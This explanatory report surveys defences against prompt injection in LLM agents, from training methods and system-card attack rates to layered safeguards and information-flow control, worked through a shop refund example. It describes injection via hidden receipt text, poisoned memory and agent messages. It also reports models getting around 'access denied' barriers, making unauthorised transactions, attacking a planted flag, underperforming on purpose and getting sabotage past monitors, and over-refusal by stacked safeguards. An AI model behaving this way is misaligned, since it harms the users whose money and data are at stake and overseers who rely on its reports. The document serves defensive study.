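SecAlign addresses a gap in StruQ's loss, which rewards the right reply but has no term that penalizes the wrong one. This would hardly matter for a classifier with two labels, because raising one probability lowers the other. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, so it can make the right reply more probable while barely changing the probability of the reply the attacker wants.

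SecAlign's training data therefore contain triples. Each has an input $x$ with a stray instruction in its data, a desirable answer $y_w$ to the developer's instruction, and an undesirable answer $y_l$ to the stray one. In the shop, $y_w$ might be a polite reply about the cracked kettle and $y_l$ a message confirming the £900 payment. Nobody has to label anything, because the stray instruction comes from another example in the same public dataset, which already includes an answer to it. Training then applies DPO, the preference method, to minimise

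$$L(\theta) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g_w - g_l)}\right), \qquad g_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

The symbols mean:

- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ for input $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
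- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly a change relative to the frozen copy counts. Chen and colleagues use 0.1.
- $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the values of $g_i$ for the desirable and the undesirable answer. A positive value means that training has made the answer more probable than it was in the frozen copy, and a negative value means less probable.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $e \approx 2.718$ is its base.

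At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so $g_w$ and $g_l$ are both 0 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training doubles the probability of the right answer and cuts the probability of the wrong answer to a hundredth of its starting value. Then $\beta\,(g_w - g_l)$ becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log 0.01) \approx 0.53$, and the loss falls to about 0.46. Most of that drop comes from making the wrong answer less likely, which StruQ's loss does not measure.

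On the two commercially aligned models, hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. The strongest automated attacks worked 1% and 8% of the time, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ. This improvement came from changing the loss function, and it did not measurably reduce the models' usefulness. The attackers in these tests had full access to the model's weights, which few real attackers have.

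But to count as successful in these tests, an attack only had to make the reply begin with a harmless test phrase, and the models had no tools and no long task to finish. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that such tests make defences that suppress everything in the data look better than they are. They built a benchmark of tasks in which an agent has to act on what it finds, for example by following a configuration file. They tested eight defences, including some outside the model, and none combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed.

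### What happens when attackers adapt

Adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change their input in response, often get past defences that looked strong against a fixed set of attacks. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated search, while defences and benchmarks still relied on hand-designed attacks. They say this creates a "false sense of security".

StruQ fits that description, as its developers reported. A buyer who saw only the 2% figure would have had no warning of the 58%. SecAlign did much better on attacks it had not seen in training, so the severity of the weakness varies. Wallace and colleagues expected their own models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

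### Current models

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a red-teaming agent called GPT-Red attacks the model during training, and the model learns to resist the attacks while still finishing legitimate tasks. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

The table lists OpenAI's results alongside figures for two Anthropic models. VentureBeat took the Claude Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, and Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, took the Claude Fable 5 figures from the June card.

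| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect injections | Average per query | 0.21%, down from 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | 1,810 attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, in coding, tool use and computer use | 15 per scenario | 8.5%, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% |
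| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41%, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 |

Within each test, newer models do much better. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. It found Claude Sonnet 5 more robust to injection than Sonnet 4.6. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI, by contrast, says Astra became both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

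Models cannot be ranked by comparing results from different tests. Opus 4.6, the older Anthropic model, looks safer than Astra if its 0% is compared with Astra's 8.5%, but less safe if its 78.6% is used instead. Both Opus 4.6 figures are for the same model, so the setting alone accounts for the difference between them.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts, and the single-attempt rate alone is not enough to predict it. If every attempt on the graphical interface had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have passed 78.6% after eight attempts, but it took 200. Some scenarios probably succeeded on the first attempt, while others resisted nearly every attempt. Even when the number of attempts is stated, a rate can mislead if it is unclear whether it counts attempts or scenarios. With 200 attempts per scenario, a success rate of 0.41% per attempt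 would mean an average of 0.8 successes per scenario, whereas success in 0.41% of scenarios would mean that almost all of them resisted every attempt.

The choice of attacks also affects the score. OpenAI's 0.21% comes from evaluations using GPT-Red, the approach it also used to train Astra, so the model's training included similar attacks. Gray Swan's 8.5% is more informative because its attacks come from outside OpenAI. But Gray Swan collected them in early 2026, months before Astra's release in September, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. Attacks adapted to Astra might succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

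Some figures reflect safeguards as well as training. The Gray Swan result is for a version of Astra with safeguards, so a buyer cannot credit all of it to the model. The Opus 4.6 figures are more useful here because they cover the model with and without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate was about 21 percentage points lower with safeguards, but still above 50%.

Researchers get different attack success rates even when they reuse each other's code. The strongest attacks succeeded against StruQ 58% and 56% of the time in its original tests but 27% and 45% of the time in SecAlign's, because the underlying models differed and the two teams counted success slightly differently.

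The most relevant result for the shop is probably that models fail more often against indirect attacks than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when an attacker typed the injection and higher ones when it arrived through tools and external content. Astra shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with failure rates of 0.01% and 0.21%. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and concluded that a base model's safety alignment does not reliably carry over once the model has tools, memory and autonomy. Testing the shop's assistant only by typing hostile messages into the chat window would therefore miss the attacks that are more likely to succeed.

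### Behaviour without an attacker

A model's resistance to injection is weak evidence of how it behaves when nobody attacks it. OpenAI tested its models for cheating on some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag hacking exercises. It planted a second flag in the software that ran the test. Taking that flag was easier than solving the problem but required attacking systems outside the assigned task. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time.

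A company could face a very different risk after changing one line of configuration to call a different model, even if its prompts, tools, permissions and monitoring stayed the same. It couldn't foresee this from the supplier's name, since Sol and Astra both come from OpenAI. The test used unusually difficult hacking problems, so its results don't predict how many tickets the shop's assistant would close unsolved. They are a good reason to test the assistant again after any change of model.

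OpenAI's workplace tests come closer to the shop's situation. OpenAI put its models into realistic email, messaging, sales and project software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. There was always a safe way to finish the task. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
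|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transaction, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

Adding the policy to Sol reduced unauthorised transactions nearly as much as replacing Sol with Astra. This is encouraging for operators, who can write a policy but cannot retrain a model. But the best combination still made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of cases. Everyday rates should be lower, because OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes.

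Another test presented the models with a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and recorded whether they looked for a way around it. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes. Astra had no failures in several other tests, but OpenAI warns, sensibly given the Claude incidents, that this does not show the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

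### Can training be a security boundary?

Many security engineers would answer no, because training only makes each attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can keep trying. At Astra's 0.21% failure rate on indirect injections, roughly one hostile query in 480 would still succeed, whereas the shop's refund cap blocks every attempt to exceed it.

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026), a researcher at IBM, separates hard enforcement, which is deterministic, from soft enforcement, which depends on a model's behaviour. The softest kind is a rule written in a prompt, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Training makes a model more reliable, but however good the training, the model is still a single layer of defence. Baracaldo therefore recommends hard enforcement wherever a rule is concrete enough to allow it.

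OpenAI's results suggest that Baracaldo is a little too dismissive of prompts. The confirmation policy is a request in a prompt, and it cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths. OpenAI had trained Astra to follow the policy, so prompts and training may work best together. But the objection is correct for a rule like the refund cap. A few lines of code can enforce the limit, so even a 4.3% failure rate is too high.

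The reply is that some rules can't be written in code. Baracaldo's own example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. No deterministic mechanism can detect it, and researchers still argue over its definition, so a soft control is the best available. The same applies to much of what the shop wants from its assistant, such as noticing when a story about a chemist is really a request for a poison recipe, or not misleading a customer about a deadline. Formal rules enforced outside the model can limit what the assistant does with money and data, but they do little to ensure that its advice is honest.

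Training also reduces the work left for other controls. If 1,000 hostile attachments like those in OpenAI's test reached the shop, about 38 would steer the model at the earlier failure rate and about 2 at Astra's. An employee who approves large refunds is more likely to examine 2 strange requests properly than 38. How much these gains add to overall protection depends on whether the layers fail independently.

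The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Training is a valuable control but a poor boundary, and an operator needs to know whether a given decision relies on it as a control or as a boundary. If the model's good behaviour is the only protection between a stranger's PDF and the shop's bank account, the design is wrong, even with the best model on the market. OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour but doesn't rely on it alone. It combines trained refusals with classifiers and offline detection to prevent misuse in cybersecurity, and it monitors Astra for misalignment whenever the model uses tools.

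A better-trained model may make one control, monitoring, less effective. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI's other tests show that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. Still, if a company replaced Sol with Astra, its monitor might catch a smaller share of the remaining misbehaviour, so the company would have to retest the monitor as well as the model.

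## What can be proved about separate layers of defence

How well a set of controls protects an application depends on which attacks each control can detect and whether the controls tend to fail at the same time. Chu offers a proof that a control in one LASM layer cannot detect an attack that stays in another. Whether controls fail together is a matter of probability, and researchers have only recently begun to measure it for LLM applications.

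### The non-transferability theorem

Chu gives each layer $L_i$ an attack surface representation $\mathcal{R}_i$, the kind of data in which attackers write attacks on that layer and defenders must look for them. The memory layer's representation is embeddings, and the tool layer's is the structured results that tools return. LASM requires these representations to be disjoint, so $\mathcal{R}_i \cap \mathcal{R}_j = \emptyset$ whenever $i \neq j$.

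The result appears as a proposition in the main text and as a theorem with more careful definitions in Appendix C. Let $X_i$ be the data that a defence can observe in $\mathcal{R}_i$.

- A defence $d$ of layer $i$ is *pure* if a fixed rule determines its alert from $X_i$ alone.
- An attack $a$ is *localised* in layer $j$ if its payload appears only in $\mathcal{R}_j$ and the data in every other layer keep the same probability distribution.

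If $d$ is a pure defence of layer $i$, $a$ is localised in layer $j$, and $i \neq j$, then

$$\Pr[d \text{ alerts} \mid a] = \Pr[d \text{ alerts} \mid \text{no attack}]$$

Because $d$ is pure, its output is a function $f(X_i)$ that equals 1 for an alert and 0 otherwise. Because $a$ is localised in layer $j$, $X_i$ has the same distribution with the attack as without it. So $f(X_i)$ does too, and the attack does not change the probability of an alert.

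For example, suppose the kitchen-appliance shop checks the signature of every tool package it installs. Hidden text in a customer's receipt doesn't change the packages, so the check gives the same result with or without the text, however strong the signature algorithm is.

The version in the main text, that $d$ adds nothing to the chance of detecting or blocking the attack, is stronger than this proof supports. A filter that wrongly blocks 5% of all tickets will also block about 5% of those carrying an attack it cannot distinguish from ordinary tickets.

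Disjointness also doesn't guarantee that the attack leaves $X_i$ unchanged, though the main text assumes it does. Embeddings and tokens are different kinds of data, but software computes embeddings from text. An attacker who rewords a memory entry to change its embedding therefore changes its tokens too, and a filter that reads tokens might detect the change. The appendix avoids this problem by including the unchanged distribution in the definition of a localised attack. This makes the theorem correct but modest, since it amounts to the claim that a detector cannot detect an attack that changes nothing it reads. The same claim holds for any way of dividing up a system, so it is not evidence for LASM's seven layers in particular.

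### Do real attacks stay in one layer?

The foundation layer, $\mathcal{R}_1$, is the most problematic because Chu describes it as the model's trained weights in one passage and as sequences of tokens in another. If it consists of tokens, hardly any attack on memory or tools is localised, because the model receives memory entries and tool results as tokens. If it consists of weights, the hidden text in the receipt leaves it unchanged, but so does a jailbreak that a customer types into the chat, even though Chu places jailbreaks in the foundation layer.

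Trained resistance can also act on text from any source. Chu's recipe for stopping indirect prompt injection, a tool-layer attack, begins with StruQ, which depends on fine-tuning. Chu's appendix excludes cases like this from the theorem, giving the example of RLHF that changes how a model reasons. The exclusion is legitimate, but it covers alignment training generally. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that training must fail against text from tools, and only experiments can show how well it works.

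*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) reports one such experiment. Three agent programs, each running on five models, received tasks containing malicious work from another agent. Han tested three versions of the attack and ran each combination of program, model and version 20 times, for 900 runs in all. Han recorded the traffic between each program and its model to see whether the program or the model had stopped the attack.

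| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the malicious work, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent program blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The models themselves stopped 64% of the attacks, although the attacks arrived as messages from another agent, which LASM treats as a separate layer.

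Han then tested labels. One of the agent programs used ordinary code to mark every message from another agent as untrusted. Han used the model and attack for which this program differed most from the other two. The model refused in all 20 runs with the warning, but the attack succeeded 60% of the time when Han replaced the warning with neutral wording. Adding a warning to text from tools cut the success rate from 95% to zero, and adding one to contaminated memory cut it from 35% to zero. These are small tests against an attacker who did not adapt to the labels, and zero successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The effect is still large, and it is hard to reconcile with reading the theorem as a limit on protection. A label that goes on every message from a channel cannot distinguish attacks from honest messages, and it helped because the model took it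 into account.

The false refund rule in the help-desk agent's memory shows another way an attack can leave its layer. When the agent saves the rule, a monitor that watches only the refund tool cannot detect the attack, as the theorem predicts. Six weeks later, the rule leads to a refund request that nobody would otherwise have made. This changes the data at the tool layer, so the attack is no longer localised, and a refund limit can block the request without detecting the rule that caused it.

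Most harmful attacks on agents have to do something similar. An attack that never changed the data at the tool layer could not move money or send an email, because the agent does both through tools. "Localised" therefore usually describes one stage of an attack. A security team can still use the theorem by listing what data each control reads and checking whether a given attack would change those data before the harm is done. Hidden text in a receipt, for example, would change the data that the refund limit reads but not the data that the signature check reads.

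### Must a defender cover every layer?

Chu concludes that a rational attacker will choose whichever layer has no defence, so every undefended layer is exploitable in the worst case. Han nearly concludes the opposite. In Han's model, an attack normally has to get into the context, past the model and past the agent program, so a defender can stop it by strengthening any one of the three.

The disagreement is about how the layers are connected. The help-desk fraud passes through the attachment, then the memory, then the refund tool, so one reliable control at any of these points is enough to stop it. The postmark-mcp package took a different route, and a shop with excellent refund controls could still have lost its email to it. The shop needs a good control on every route to serious harm. This is a weaker requirement than a good control in every layer, but it is harder to check because someone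 has to identify the routes.

A control can also block a route only partly. Han found that when an agent program refused to let the model write a file, the model often tried the terminal or edited the configuration instead. For one model and attack, one agent program stopped every attempt even though the model complied each time, while another let every attempt through.

### The arithmetic of defence in depth

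The "Swiss cheese" model of accidents pictures each defence as a slice with holes in it, and harm occurs when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this picture to AI safety and asks whether its methods have failure modes in common. The picture becomes a calculation once each control has a miss rate $m_i$, the probability that it fails to stop an attack. If the controls fail independently, an attack gets past all of them with probability

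$$P = m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n$$

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this formula to answer its complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant's training fails to stop 20% of hostile attachments, a guard model that reviews each proposed action misses 10%, and a refund limit misses the 5% that request less than the limit. If the three fail independently, an attack passes all three with probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001.

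Independence is a strong assumption because it requires the guard to miss only 10% of the attacks that fool the assistant, and these may be the subtle ones. In the worst case, every attack that the guard misses also fools the assistant. Both then fail on 10% of attacks instead of 2%, and if the refund limit is still independent, an attack passes all three layers with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

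Most real pairs of controls probably fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two controls that see the same input:

$$P = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two controls' failures. For the assistant and the guard, the probability that both miss is $0.02 + 0.12\rho$. With these miss rates, $\rho$ cannot exceed about 0.67, which gives the worst case of 0.1. A moderate correlation of 0.3 gives 0.056, nearly three times the 0.02 for independent controls.

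Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently passes with probability $P$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts passes is $1 - (1-P)^n$.

| How the three controls fail | Chance that one attempt passes | At least one success in 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | 0.001 | 63% | 693 |
| Assistant and guard with correlation 0.3 | 0.0028 | 94% | 248 |
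| Assistant and guard together as often as possible | 0.005 | 99% | 139 |
| All three together as often as possible | 0.05 | Nearly 100% | 14 |

In the last row, the three controls together stop no more attacks than the best one alone. But an extra control can help despite correlation. In the third row, 20% of attacks get past the assistant alone, and adding the guard cuts this to 10%.

The attempts may not be independent either. Han saw models refuse and comply on different runs with the same input, so an attack that fails against a model may succeed when repeated word for word. Repetition doesn't help against a refund limit, which produces the same result every time. In tests of repeated injections against Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attempts succeeded much less often than independent attempts would have, which suggests that the formula can overestimate the risk. It can also underestimate the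 risk when an attacker learns from each failure.

The defender can influence the number of attempts. If the shop noticed the failures and shut the attacker out after ten, the chance of a success would be about 1% with independent controls and 5% in the third row. That is a bigger improvement than most shops could get by tuning a filter, provided the attacker can't open another account.

### Why controls fail together

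Similar models may make similar mistakes. If the shop makes its guard by fine-tuning the same base model that the assistant runs on, the guard may miss the same harmful wording that the assistant misses, because both learned from the same text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares this to an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. It also describes a newer study of programs written by twelve AI models for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

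Controls can fail together even when they are nothing alike, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. A polite request for a plausible amount might get past a guard model, a pattern filter and a tired employee. They can also fail together because they share information. If the guard reads the assistant's summary of a ticket instead of the ticket itself, a mistake in the summary misleads both the guard and the assistant. Something like this happened when one of Anthropic's monitors accepted Claude Mythos 5's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. An attacker who knows about both controls can also search for a single input that defeats them together.

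### Two judges, or a judge and a rule

The clearest measurement so far is in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). Yang tested several LLM judges and a layer of 174 text-pattern rules on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which should be blocked.

| Pair of controls | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both | Equivalent number of independent layers |
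|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models as judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

The last column gives Yang's own measure, $\ln P / \ln g$, where $P$ is the share of actions that both controls missed and $g$ is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. For the two judges this is $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105 \approx 1.3$, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent one would have.

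Yang did not test a guard that shares a base model with the agent. The nearest comparison is a pair of judges from the same company. Pairing a DeepSeek judge with each of the others gave about as many layers as that pair, between 1.26 and 1.43. On this evidence, changing the kind of control helps more than changing the supplier.

A control's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the judges would have stopped every newly caught action anyway. One judge often sent actions to a human instead of deciding. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't, so its value depends on whether anybody is there to review them.

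The good result for rules warrants some caution. It rests on seven actions that both controls missed, and Yang's formal tests did not establish independence. The rules also missed 53% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions they had not been written for. No one adapted the actions to get past the controls, and an attacker who could read the 174 rules could probably write an action that matches none of them.

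### A stack under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who knew the defences. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older, weakly aligned open model, and had a program search for wording that would get harmful requests past them. The safeguards included a guard model, filters for odd text, probes that read the main model's internal activations, and a system prompt that encouraged refusal.

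The guard model alone let through 3% of the attacks, and the full stack let through 2%. Without the guard, the strongest of the other six safeguards let through 65%, and all six together let through 57%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also estimated the combined rate for the six by counting the requests that got past every one of them in separate tests. That estimate was 47%, which was 10 percentage points too low even though it allowed for overlap between the safeguards.

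The six separate rates, which ranged from 65% to 75%, can't simply be multiplied to get a combined rate, because each safeguard was tested with the same model behind it. Each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so the product, about 14%, would count them six times.

The experiment does not show that the safeguards failed together because they surrounded the same model. No pair's failures were clearly more correlated than those of two separate runs of the attack against the model with no safeguards. Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Among pairs without the guard, this accounted for 71% of the correlation on Vicuna but only 34% on Llama-2, which refuses more readily. A shared base model remains a plausible cause of joint failure, but the size of its effect is unknown.

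Even the strong guard model looked weaker against a second attack program, which rewrote its own prompts. The guard let through 19%, although this program had only a thirtieth of the search budget. A miss rate therefore depends on both the control and the attacker, and a team that multiplies rates from different suppliers' tests may be combining rates measured against different attacks.

Extra layers also block harmless requests. The undefended model refused 8% of a set of harmless requests, while the full stack refused 83%, more than the 60% expected from testing the layers separately.

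### When the attacker chooses the gap

The measurements support combining a model with ordinary code, which fits Baracaldo's preference for hard enforcement. But Yang's deterministic rules missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked, because a rule that always runs can still fail to cover an attack.

The refund limit has the same weakness. It blocks every request above the limit and none below it, so the invented miss rate of 5% is an average over attackers, most of whom ask for more than the limit. An attacker who learns the limit will ask for slightly less. The limit's miss rate for that attacker is 1, and the chance that an attempt passes rises from 0.001 to 0.02, even if the assistant and the guard fail independently. After 35 attempts, at least one success is more likely than not. The attacker still can't get more than the limit from any one refund, even if all the other controls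 fail.

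## Formal rules enforced outside the model

The shop's refund limit checks only the size of a refund. Ordinary code can also check where the amount, the card number and the decision to pay came from. Information-flow control does this by labelling each piece of data and enforcing rules on where it may go. These rules don't depend on detecting an attack, so an attacker can't get around them by rewording the hidden text in a receipt. This is one way to follow OWASP's advice to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions.

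### Noninterference and labels

The strictest goal of information-flow control is noninterference, which means that untrusted input cannot change protected actions. Imagine running the shop's assistant twice on the same ticket, once with an honest receipt and once with a receipt that contains hidden instructions. Under noninterference, the hidden instructions make no difference to its refunds. A language model's output is partly random, so the definition compares probabilities. If $x$ and $x'$ are two sets of inputs that agree on everything trusted, then for every protected action $a$

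$$\Pr[a \mid x] = \Pr[a \mid x']$$

Here the defender wants the equality to hold. Chu's theorem about detectors is a similar equation, but that equality is bad for the defender because a detector whose alerts never change cannot detect the attack.

Labels make this goal enforceable. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the integrity labels T for trusted data and U for untrusted data. A result takes the least trusted label among its inputs. If code computes $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the label of $z$ is

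$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad \text{where } T \sqcup T = T \text{ and } T \sqcup U = U$$

The join operator, written $\sqcup$, combines two labels. Because no one can be sure which parts of a language model's context influenced its output, the output is labeled with the join of the labels on everything in the context.

Confidentiality labels work similarly. Each label can list the people who may read a piece of data, and a result may go only to people on every input's list. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply from the customer's order, which the customer and staff may read, and a fraud memo that only staff may read. The draft's label is {customer, staff} ∩ {staff} = {staff}, so the code must not send it to the customer.

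### Labelling the refund call

For the cracked kettle, the labels are as follows:

- The customer's request is T, because Costa and colleagues treat the user as trusted.
- The attached PDF is U, because anyone could have written it.
- The price and card number in the account record are T, because the shop's payment system wrote them.

The decision to make the refund call, the amount and the card number each need a label. Suppose the shop pays automatically only if all three are labeled T. If the card number is untrusted, the shop blocks the refund. If the card number is trusted but the decision or the amount is not, the shop sends the refund to an employee.

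| What happens | Decision | Amount | Card | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model plans from the request alone, and code copies the amount and card from the account record | T | T | T | The call runs |
| A second model extracts the amount from the PDF | T | U | T | An employee decides |
| A second model extracts the amount and the card from the PDF | T | U | U | The code blocks the call |
| The main model reads the PDF, then asks for a refund with an amount and card that code stored earlier | U | T | T | An employee decides |

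In the second row, the refund needs approval even if the receipt correctly gives the price as £45, because labels record where data came from, not whether it is true. In the last row, the amount and card are right, but hidden text may have prompted the refund.

The first label is lenient, since a customer who falsely claims that the kettle arrived broken still gets T in every column. Costa and colleagues also allow finer labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data, but these are awkward here because the join gives a price the customer's label whenever code looks it up with an order number that the customer typed. The shop would still need its refund cap, and might also need a photograph of the kettle.

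### CaMeL: planning before reading

The approach goes back to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023), which proposed a design for assistants that can resist prompt injection. A privileged model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted text, which is handled by a quarantined model that has no tools. This prevents the text from determining which actions the agent takes, but an attacker can still corrupt the data that a correctly chosen action uses, such as the card number in a refund.

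CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds labels to close that gap. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its procedure:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It keeps the results in variables that the privileged model does not see.
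3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value of a fixed type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches "capabilities" to every value, recording its sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and either allows or denies it.

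A simplified plan for the kettle might be:

```python
order = find_order(customer_id, "kettle")
receipt = read_attachment(ticket_id)
date = ask_reader("What is the purchase date?", receipt)
refund(order.id, order.price, order.card, note=date)
```

Hidden text in the receipt could change the date in the note but could not add a second refund, because the plan was complete before any model read the receipt. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by trusted information. If the plan contains a conditional, untrusted data may affect which branch runs but cannot create a new branch.

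The guarantee relies on several trusted parts. The threat model for CaMeL and FIDES assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools' code can be trusted, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. The interpreter and the policies must also be correct. CaMeL therefore treats a model's output as untrusted only after the model has read untrusted text.

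Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. They paired 16 tasks with nine attacks and repeated each run three times. Some of the attacked runs did not finish.

| CaMeL rerun | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
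| GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Separating planning from reading stopped most of the attacks. The policies stopped the few that remained but cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half. However, the benchmark overstates how well separation works alone, which makes the policies look less worthwhile than they are. In about two thirds of the pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, an attack that needs the payment tool fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions. An attacker who could choose when to attack would wait for a task that involves a payment.

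In two of the successful attacks, the planner undid the separation. The task was to follow the instructions in a file precisely, so the planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested. Without policies, an attacker who controlled the file could direct the agent.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL does not mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL has no proof ruling out such mistakes, and its designers called formalising CaMeL a "crucial direction" for later work.

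### FIDES: labels that follow the agent

CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, which is awkward for a task whose next step depends on what a document contains. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, chooses one step at a time:

1. A tool returns a result, with a label on each field.
2. If a field is less trusted than the model's current context, code stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
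3. The model can pass the variable to another tool by name. Code then inserts the contents, which keep their label.
4. If the model needs a fact from the variable, it can send a question to an isolated model without tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the appropriate label.
5. The model can also inspect a variable directly. The context then takes on the variable's label, which may prevent later actions.
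6. Before each tool call, code checks the labels against a policy.

Two basic policies cover most cases. One permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if its label is T. The other permits data to leave only if every recipient may read it. A shop can also relax a policy for answers that carry little information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight categories at most three, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. Even a yes-or-no answer can do harm, however, if it decides whether the customer gets a refund.

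For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It prevents secret data from flowing directly to places an outsider can observe, but the outsider may still infer something about the secrets from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect forbid calls with publicly visible results once the agent had used a tool that might read secrets. The proof assumes that the model is deterministic, that the labels are correct, and that user messages, system messages and tool descriptions can be trusted.

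Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four parts of AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| AgentDojo result | Basic agent, no policy checks | Basic agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Workspace tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
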